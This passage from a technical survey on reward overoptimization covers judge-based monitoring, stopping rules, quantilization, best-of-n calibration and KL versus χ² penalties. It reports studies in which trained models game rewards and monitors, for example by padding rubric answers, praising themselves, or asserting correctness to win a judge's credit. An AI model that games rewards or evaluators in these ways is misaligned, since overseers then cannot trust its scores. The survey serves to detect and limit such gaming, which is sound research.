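The editing test takes few resources and can be informative. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied it to answers for 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The reward thus favoured long lists over sound decisions before any training.

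During training, the clearest warning is a fall in the reserved judge's score while the inferred reward rises. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts its curve up or down, so it cannot cause this divergence. The size of the gap between the two scores is less informative, because the optimizer's curse widens it even when optimization is still helping.

The correlation between reward and correctness also needs careful interpretation. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked it while training a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. The correlation stayed near zero, which correctly showed that the reward was unrelated to correctness. Their expectation that a healthy reward has a correlation near 1 is too strict, because even harmless errors lower the correlation among high-scoring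 responses. The sign of the covariance within each prompt is a better guide to whether the reward is healthy.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a check that needs no outside judge. They sample responses from the current policy with the rubric provided, then measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 or higher, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, it does not detect flaws in the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving to the end of the run, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

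### When the judge shares the reward's errors

All these comparisons depend on the reserved judge making different mistakes from the inferred reward. Suppose the inferred reward is $R + e$ and the judge's score is $R + se$, where $s$ is the share of the error that the judge repeats. If further optimization lowers $R$ by 0.5 and raises $e$ by 2, the judge's score falls by 0.5 when $s = 0$. The score does not change when $s = 0.25$, which hides the decline in $R$, and it rises by 0.5 when $s = 0.5$.

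Some evidence suggests that judges share errors. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge also measured a decline, but a smaller one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges came from OpenAI, so the mistakes of judges from different developers might be less similar.

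A monitor can also fail because it measures the same features as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk built a monitor from citation counts, legal terms and length. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. This was a single training run with a deliberately crude reward, but the same failure could happen less visibly when the reward and the monitor both score a confident tone highly.

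Using two outside judges helps only if they agree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two models from different families to compare science answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs, and the other preferred it in 90%. More model judges would not resolve such a disagreement, so human experts are needed.

Benchmarks have a similar weakness. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for self-praise, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that uses a model as its judge, it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of a model trained without the self-praise reward.

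### Noise and saturated scores

Small samples can hide the turning point. If each checkpoint is scored on one response to each of 300 prompts, and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two checkpoints' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.08. A fall of 0.1 would then be hard to tell from noise. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint and sampling several responses to each prompt both reduce the noise.

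The optimizer's curse also applies when we choose the checkpoint that the judge scores highest, so we need fresh labels to estimate how good that checkpoint is.

The inferred reward can also reach its maximum. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. For those prompts, the rubric score doesn't show which response is best, and its covariance with the judge's score is zero. This makes step 4 harder to interpret, since a covariance near zero may mean that the reward no longer distinguishes between responses.

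### Relabelling and refitting

New labels on the current policy's outputs show the errors that optimization has found. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a newly fitted reward model for each round. If every round has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

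$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

With the illustrative constants from earlier, refitting once, halfway to the old turning point, raises the gold reward at the old turning point from 1.5 to 2.5. The turning point moves to $k$ times its original distance.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that later rounds gain as much as the first. It also has no upper limit as $k$ grows, so the formula must fail for very short rounds. Even under these assumptions, refitting does not reduce the ordinary noise that $\alpha$ reflects.

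A stricter prompt can sometimes correct a judge without new human labels, but only for flaws that somebody has already noticed. *OPD Before RL* found that its judge could give high scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct. The scores fell when the prompt told the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited.

Refitting also can't remove the labellers' own errors. If they prefer confident answers, they will do so in the new round too, and the policy will already have learned to supply them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. The reserved judge should therefore stay out of the refitting. If its verdicts are used as training data, later rounds need a different judge.

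## Stopping early and other limits on optimization strength

A reserved judge usually reveals the turning point only after the policy has passed it. Designers can also limit optimization in advance, using what they know about the reward's error or about ordinary behaviour. One such limit is the KL penalty, which acted like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks result shows that, under weak conditions, some limited amount of optimization helps, but not how much.

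### Why true reward turns at a boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. In a finite problem, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, optimizing a reward means moving as far as possible in one direction within the polytope. The occupancy measure keeps all the information about the agent's behaviour, because dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by its sum over actions gives the policy in every state $s$ the agent visits.

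With two states and two actions, the solid is a flat figure with at most four corners. Suppose a robot can clean or wait, and each step is day or night with equal probability whatever it does. Waiting earns nothing. The true reward for cleaning is 2 by day and −1 at night, when it wakes people, but the inferred reward is 2 by day and 1 at night. If we plot the probability of cleaning by day on the horizontal axis and the probability of cleaning at night on the vertical axis, the possible policies fill a square.

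The policy starts in the middle of the square, where the robot cleans half the time in each state. Inferred reward rises fastest in the direction that goes two units right for each unit up. The policy follows that line until it reaches the right side of the square, where the robot always cleans by day. It can then only move up that side, as the robot cleans more at night.

| Point on the path | Cleans by day | Cleans at night | Inferred reward per step | True reward per step |
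|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reaches the side | 100% | 75% | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Night cleaning does harm from the start, but at first the gains from daytime cleaning outweigh it. Once the robot always cleans by day, further optimization only adds harmful night cleaning.

The same thing happens in larger problems, where the polytope has $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions and the path bends at many faces. Karwowski and colleagues measure reward error by the projected angle, which is the angle between the two rewards after removing everything that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. This angle, a STARC distance in another form, is 0° for rewards that rank all policies identically, 180° for opposite rewards, and 53° in the robot example.

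If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the solid, true reward rises along the first straight stretch. At each later bend, the path may turn in a direction that lowers true reward. On the path of steepest ascent, each stretch gains no more inferred return per unit of distance than the one before, so true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

Real training follows this path only roughly. If the robot instead chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, lowering the temperature traces a curve inside the square. True reward peaks at 0.545, at a temperature of about 0.6, and then settles at the same 0.5.

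### How often true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how common the fall is using problems small enough to solve numerically: gridworlds, grids with a cliff, random problems with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped problems. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimized each proxy at 27 strengths, using both a Boltzmann policy and an entropy bonus.

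True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points. This figure does not estimate how often real inferred rewards fail, because real errors are not random blends. It also includes falls of any size, and most were small. In follow-up experiments on random problems, the fall averaged at most about 3% of the range of true returns, counting runs without a fall as zero.

In the follow-up experiments, a larger angle between the rewards led to larger falls (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34). Agents that gave more weight to future reward had slightly larger falls. The number of states made no significant difference, so the falls are probably not small just because the problems were small.

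### A stopping rule based on the angle

Suppose the true reward is at most an angle $\theta$ from the inferred one, and the next training step moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the inferred reward. The step is then at most $\varphi+\theta$ from the true reward. It increases every possible true reward if $\varphi+\theta$ is below 90° and decreases at least one if the sum is above 90°.

The inferred return gained per unit of movement is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, and $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$ exactly when the sum exceeds 90°. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

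$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\big[J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)\big]}{\|\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|M\hat R\|.$$

Here $M\hat R$ is the projected inferred reward, and its length is the fastest possible rate of gain. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because $\mu$ sums to one, and is unnecessary under the paper's convention. With $\theta = 10°$, training stops once the rate of gain falls below 17% of the maximum. At 30° the threshold is 50%, and at 90° training stops immediately. This inequality follows the paper's Corollary 1, but the loop condition in the paper's pseudocode appears to reverse it, which would normally halt training before the first step.

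In the robot example, sliding up the side of the square gains inferred reward at 45% of the maximum rate. A designer who knows the angle is 53° uses its sine, 0.8, as the stopping threshold. Since 45% is below that threshold, the designer stops at the side, where true reward is highest. A designer who believes the angle is at most 20° uses a threshold of 0.34, so never stops early and ends with a true reward of 0.5.

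The rule is optimal in a worst-case sense. Up to the stopping point, no step has lowered the return under any true reward within the angle $\theta$, and one more step would lower it for at least one such reward. If the path is concave, the chosen policy also has the highest minimum true return of any policy on the path, where the minimum is over all rewards of a fixed size within $\theta$ (Corollary 1).

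That holds for the robot but not in every problem, because the reward whose return starts to fall isn't always the one with the lowest return. Suppose cleaning has inferred rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in three equally common states. With $\theta = 16°$, the rule stops before the last stretch of the path, but finishing the path would raise the smallest possible gain over the starting policy by about 2%.

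Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective that can be maximized to get the policy with the best worst-case return, without following a path. The objective is the inferred return minus a penalty proportional to $\tan\theta$ and to the length of the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the projected reward. It is concave in the occupancy measure, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

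### The price of stopping

When given the true angle, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it usually also lost true reward that further optimization would have gained. The table gives the results for Boltzmann policies. The averages and medians for the entropy bonus were within about 2 points of those in the table.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median lost | Largest gain from stopping |
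|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42% | 4% |
| Gridworld with a free path to the goal | 41% | 37% | 60% |
| Gridworld | 31% | 22% | 20% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% | 45% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 42% |

Even when full optimization would have caused a fall in true return, stopping early did not always give a better result. A regression on those runs implies that the rule helped only when the fall it prevented was larger than about a fifth of the range of true returns. The rule therefore makes sense when any fall would be unacceptable, as Karwowski and colleagues conclude, but it is a poor way to maximize average performance.

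The rule stops so early partly because it guards against the worst direction of error, which is rare in a large space. For example, a problem with 100 states and four actions has 300 dimensions. If the true reward is 30° from the inferred one in a random direction, the rule stops when the rate of gain falls below 50% of the maximum. But even at 7%, the next step has only about a 2% chance of lowering the true reward. This shows how cautious the rule is, but it doesn't justify a threshold as low as 7%, because real errors may point in worse directions than random ones.

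Underestimating $\theta$ can remove the protection entirely, as in the robot example, while overestimating it only makes training stop sooner. The rule remains safe if the optimizer's rate of gain rises and falls, because the test applies to each step separately, but training may then stop at a poor point.

So the designer needs a reliable upper limit on $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest deriving one from the reward-learning method and the amount of data, or having experts judge true rewards directly and computing the angle from their answers. A correlation of 0.9 between true and inferred rewards corresponds to an angle of 26°, but only if the correlation weights every state-action pair equally. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' online summary called this uniform weighting strange and argued for giving more weight to behaviour that is likely to occur.

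The objection is serious for language models because nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, so an angle that weights all strings equally would mostly measure whether the two rewards agree about gibberish. The rule also needs occupancy measures. In a small problem, solving linear equations gives them exactly, but in a large one they have to be estimated from sampled behaviour, which is noisy and can take a lot of time or computation.

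The rule may be more useful as a signal to collect information. The paper's appendix describes a procedure that obtains a better estimate of the true reward whenever the next step could do harm, then continues with the smaller $\theta$. The procedure reaches the best policy if these estimates converge on the true reward. In the robot example, the signal would come just when the question of night cleaning starts to matter. Karwowski and colleagues don't test the procedure.

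### Stopping after repeated falls

A simpler rule needs only evaluation scores. *EvalStop* (2026), a scheduler for computers that run many language-model training jobs, ends a job after $k$ consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. It uses this rule instead of more sophisticated statistical tests because $k$ is easy to interpret.

The choice of $k$ depends on the noise. If true reward is flat and the scores are independent, any four consecutive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of falling three times, so with $k = 3$ and frequent evaluations, a false alarm is likely in a long run. But if the scores are noisy, a slow decline may also continue for a long time without three falls in a row.

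### Quantilization

Another way to limit optimization is to cap how much more likely it can make any outcome. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. The reference distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

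A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ of actions divides their reference probabilities by $q$ and sets the rest to zero, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. The expected value of any harm therefore grows by a factor of at most $1/q$. With $q = 0.01$, a harm that has a one in a million chance under the reference distribution has at most a one in ten thousand chance under the quantilizer.

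Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of true reward. If the inferred reward never underestimates an action's true reward, and overestimates it by at most $k$ on average over the reference behaviour, then the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected inferred reward minus $k/q$.

No other method has a better guarantee under these assumptions. If a policy makes some action $1/q$ times as likely, the whole overestimate might fall on that action, and the loss would be $k/q$. Among policies that stay within the cap, the quantilizer has the highest inferred reward because it makes the highest-scoring actions as likely as the cap allows.

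The guarantee also helps in choosing $q$. If inferred rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the guaranteed true reward is highest when $q$ is about 0.2 for $k = 0.1$ and about 0.03 for $k = 0.01$. A reference policy with fewer hidden harms therefore permits much stronger selection.

In Gans's three-response example, the worst response has the highest inferred reward and a reference probability of 2%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ gets a true reward of 0.88, higher than the 0.862 that the best KL penalty achieves. Its true reward falls to 0.80 with $q = 0.1$ and to 0.40 with $q = 0.02$, where it always gives the worst response. The cap gives little protection against a flaw that is already fairly common in the reference distribution.

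Quantilization has other weaknesses.

- **Underestimated benefits.** If the inferred reward can also be too low by any amount, Carey proves that only imitating the reference distribution has a guarantee. Reference behaviour may be acceptable on average only because rare, large benefits offset frequent harms, and the quantilizer could discard the actions that bring those benefits.
- **Limited harms.** If the overestimate for a single action has a known maximum but benefits may be unlimited, Carey shows that either full optimization or pure imitation has the best guarantee.
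- **Repeated decisions.** Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the cap compounds. If an agent quantilizes each of six steps with $q = 0.1$, a harmful plan can become a million times as likely. Quantilizing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but then the agent needs a reference distribution over whole plans.
- **The reference distribution.** Everything depends on a distribution whose ordinary actions are safe. MIRI also notes trouble when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

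Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. When trained with a standard learning algorithm, the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, they got more true reward than the algorithms that fully optimized the poor reward.

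The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, where it learned from about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations. In a hill-climbing car game and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey points out that a network trained on a limited number of demonstrations only approximates the distribution in the theorem.

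According to a comment in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. For a single prompt, one can sample instead of training, by drawing 1,000 responses from the original model and returning one at random from the 10 with the highest inferred reward. This makes no response more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original model.

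*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes best-of-$n$ as a naive way to quantilize. Best-of-100 has the same cap of 100 and needs a tenth of the samples, but its average inferred reward is slightly lower, at 2.51 standard deviations compared with 2.67 for an exact quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. The same essay notes that any such cap also limits useful behaviour, since a single draw from a model of good human behaviour is very unlikely to attempt to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

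### Choosing n in best-of-n

Capping $n$ also limits optimization, but accuracy can still fall if the cap is too high. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among $n$ answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Subtracting an estimate of the reward's uncertainty from the reward, a form of pessimism, reduced both declines.

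The peak can also come early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites 2023 experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-$n$ got worse beyond $n = 16$. A quarter of the preference labels in those experiments were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

The two-part regret bound from Huang and colleagues gives a rough starting value. Ignoring constants, the bound is $R_{\max}C/n + \varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is smallest at

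$$n = \left(\frac{2R_{\max}C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $C = 10$, this is about 160 for a reward error of 0.01 and about 34 for an error of 0.1. The true constants are unknown, so these values are useful mainly for seeing how $n$ should change with the quality of the reward.

#### Calibrating n with labels

Labels allow a more direct choice. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method called HedgeTune that uses a sample of reference responses with both inferred and true scores. The "true" scores can come from an expensive judge. If $u$ is a response's position in the ranking by inferred reward, from 0 to 1, and $r(u)$ is the average true reward at that position, then at the turning point

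$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The left side is the rate at which average true reward changes with $n$. HedgeTune estimates it from the sample and finds where it crosses zero.

One can also estimate the result of best-of-$n$ from the same data without the integral. If $M$ labelled responses are sorted from lowest to highest inferred reward, the response in place $i$ has weight $(i/M)^n - ((i-1)/M)^n$. The weighted average of the true scores estimates the expected true score for that $n$, so one can compare many values of $n$ with a single set of labels. With several prompts, one should rank the responses within each prompt and average the results.

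The number of labels needed grows with $n$, because only the highest-scoring responses have much weight in the estimate. With 1,000 labelled responses, the estimate for best-of-100 is about as precise as an average of 20 labels. When $n$ is large, labelling extra high-scoring responses is safer than relying on the estimate.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. When true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a value of $n$ near the peak. When the inferred reward conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

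True reward can have more than one turning point as $n$ grows, although they also state a theorem that it has at most one, whatever the true reward is. Suppose that true reward is 1 for responses ranked between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average true reward is then 0.40 for a single draw, 0.61 for $n = 3$, 0.05 for $n = 50$ and 0.99 for $n = 5{,}000$. The theorem holds if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a search should compare the whole range of $n$ that the labels can support and not stop at the first peak.

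Soft best-of-$n$ offers finer control by drawing $n$ responses and picking one with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat R/\lambda)$. In one synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, the inferred reward misranked only the top 5% of responses. The best $\lambda$ then raised true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50.

#### Estimating n without labels

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a rule that needs no labels. Best-of-$n$ succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores for correct answers are normal with mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and scores for wrong answers are normal with $m_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly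 the mean plus $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, the two maxima meet at

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(m_c-m_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Beyond $n^*$, selection increasingly favors wrong answers. The formula for $n^*$ is very sensitive to its inputs. With a gap of 1 between the means, $n^*$ is about 7 when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, but about 3,000 when the larger one is 1.25.

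$n^*$ also marks where wrong answers catch up with correct ones, which is not quite where accuracy peaks. For a gap of 1.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the formula gives $n^* = 90$. If half of all answers are correct, accuracy in that example peaks at about 76% near $n = 10$ and falls to about 70% by $n = 90$. Yano and colleagues acknowledge the difference, although $n^*$ was close to the best value in their synthetic tests.

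When the rule is used, nobody knows which answers are correct, so it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for each question and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. After at least 32 draws, it stops sampling if the lower-mean distribution has the larger variance and the estimated $n^*$ is no larger than the number of draws so far.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. They report detailed results for one reward model, for which accuracy often declined at large $n$. The rule improved accuracy and used far fewer samples in the cases where accuracy declined, but it did not improve accuracy where it kept rising. The method fails if wrong answers score higher on average, and the two fitted groups might also reflect something other than correctness, such as length.

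### What each limit requires

For a chatbot, labels on ordinary responses are usually easier to get than a reliable bound on $\theta$ or a provably safe reference distribution, so calibrating $n$ is the most practical of these limits when there is enough compute for best-of-$n$. Quantilization is better when the designer trusts ordinary behaviour but can't say where the reward is wrong.

| Limit | What the designer needs in advance | What happens if that is wrong |
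|---|---|---|
| Angle rule | An upper bound on $\theta$, and occupancy measures | Too small a bound can remove all protection, and too large a bound wastes true reward |
| Stopping after $k$ falls | An evaluation with different errors from the reward | Training continues past the peak |
| Quantilization | A reference distribution with a small average overestimate $k$ | Selection can make the reference policy's hidden harms up to $1/q$ times as likely |
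| $n$ from the regret bound | The reward error $\varepsilon$ and the coverage $C$ | $n$ may be far too large or too small |
| $n$ from labels | True scores for reference responses, including enough high-scoring ones | The estimate is unreliable at large $n$ |
| $n$ from the two score groups | Correct answers that score higher on average, with roughly normal scores | The rule may stop at the wrong point or not at all |

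## Penalizing departure from known behaviour

The designer chooses a penalty that grows with the policy's distance from a reference policy, subtracts it from the inferred return, and maximizes the difference. The policy then moves away from the reference policy only where the gain in inferred reward is at least as large as the possible error.

### Why a penalty can protect true reward

Let $\Gamma(\pi)$ be an upper bound on the return error at each policy, so that $|J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_R(\pi)|\le\Gamma(\pi)$ for every $\pi$. Suppose $\hat\pi$ maximizes $J_{\hat R}(\pi)-\Gamma(\pi)$, and let $\pi'$ be any rival policy. Then

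$$\begin{aligned}
J_R(\hat\pi) &\ge J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)-\Gamma(\hat\pi) \\
&\ge J_{\hat R}(\pi')-\Gamma(\pi') \\
&\ge J_R(\pi')-2\Gamma(\pi').
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines use the error bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the maximizer. The true return of $\hat\pi$ therefore falls short of that of any alternative $\pi'$ by at most $2\Gamma(\pi')$. This bound doesn't include $\Gamma(\hat\pi)$ because the objective already subtracts it. Maximizing without the penalty only limits the shortfall to $\Gamma(\pi')+\Gamma(\hat\pi)$, and $\Gamma(\hat\pi)$ can be very large.

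Suppose policy A has an inferred return of 5 with an error of at most $\Gamma(A)=1$, and policy B has an inferred return of 9 with an error of at most $\Gamma(B)=8$. Plain maximization picks B, whose true return could be 1 when A's is 6. That loss of 5 is more than $2\Gamma(A)=2$. If the penalty subtracts each policy's error bound, A scores 4 and B scores 1, so the optimizer picks A and gets a true return of at least 4. The penalty can also make the optimizer miss a better policy, since B's true return could be as high as 17.

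If we measure returns as gains over the reference policy, the reference policy's gain is zero under both rewards, so $\Gamma(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can be zero. Taking $\pi'=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the lemma then shows that the penalized policy is never worse than the reference policy. This guarantee depends on $\Gamma$ being an upper bound, which requires some assumption about the errors.

### The KL penalty

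Developers of language models usually maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In training, this amounts to subtracting $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each response. The best policy for a prompt, as stated earlier, is

$$\pi_\lambda=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat R/\lambda)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(\hat R/\lambda)\big].$$

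Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\lambda\log Z-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi=\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy.

The KL penalty fits the lemma if the errors are well behaved. If the reward errors on reference responses are normal with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the error in a policy's gain is at most

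$$\sigma_e\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}\;\le\;\lambda D_{\text{KL}}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The constant $\sigma_e^2/(2\lambda)$ does not affect which policy is best, so the usual penalty can serve as $\Gamma$. The optimized policy can then be worse than the reference policy by at most this constant, even if errors tend to be large where true reward is low. With $\sigma_e=0.1$, this constant is 0.05 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda=0.01$.

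### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the inferred reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average inferred reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward has light tails, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

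Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reference response has an error above $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. Their construction slightly raises the probability of errors above a chosen threshold without changing anything else.

| Error threshold | Probability of exceeding it, reference | Same, new policy | Gain in inferred reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
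| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 | 630 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.06% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 400,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 250 million |

In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, and true reward can change by at most 0.000016. Yet inferred reward rises by 24, and a KL penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ would subtract only 0.00005.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's responses. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

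Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. The chat model's probability of writing that string was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in inferred reward, at a large KL divergence of 13.4.

This is reasonable evidence that these two models do not have the problem, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. A reward with a fixed range, such as a rubric score, cannot have heavy tails. Clipping an unbounded reward also removes them but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards may have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

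Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that strong optimization is beneficial. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward. Gao and colleagues instead measured declines in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think occurred because the errors depended on the true reward. The theorem about heavy tails establishes only that harmful policies with low KL divergence exist. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think inferred reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

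### The χ² penalty

χ² divergence fits the error bound better because it grows along with the exploitation of errors, as the table shows. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the error in a one-step policy's gain is at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This bound holds for any error distribution with a finite standard deviation under the reference policy.

One can subtract either $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$ or the simpler penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\chi^2$ from the inferred reward. The simpler penalty is at least $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}-\sigma_e^2/(2\lambda)$, so the policy it produces can be worse than the reference policy by at most $\sigma_e^2/(2\lambda)$. The KL penalty gives the same bound when the errors are normally distributed, but the $\chi^2$ penalty does not need that assumption.

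The best policy under the simpler penalty is

$$\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat R-c}{\lambda}\right\},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability therefore grows linearly with inferred reward instead of exponentially. If inferred rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, the χ² penalty can make a response at most 11 times as likely, while the KL penalty can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

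A stronger KL penalty also lowers that ratio, but it weakens useful optimization more. Suppose two common responses have correctly inferred rewards of 0.1 and 0, and a bad response has a reference probability of 0.1% and an inferred reward of 1.

| Penalty | Better common response | Worse common response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| KL, $\lambda=0.1$ | 6% | 2% | 92% |
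| KL, $\lambda=0.4$ | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| χ², $\lambda=0.1$ | 74% | 25% | 1% |

The last two rows limit the bad response equally well, but the χ² penalty shifts much more probability towards the better common response.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, applied the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's reward for a response, $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with

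$$\lambda\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

and clips large differences between two responses' rewards. The new term corresponds to a χ² penalty. The logarithm stays because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, and it is then impossible to recover the reward from the policy.

They prove that with $n$ comparisons, the regret against any policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, where $C^*=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. As in the lemma, the penalty cancels the error at the chosen policy, so the only coverage that matters is how well $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers $\pi^*$. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

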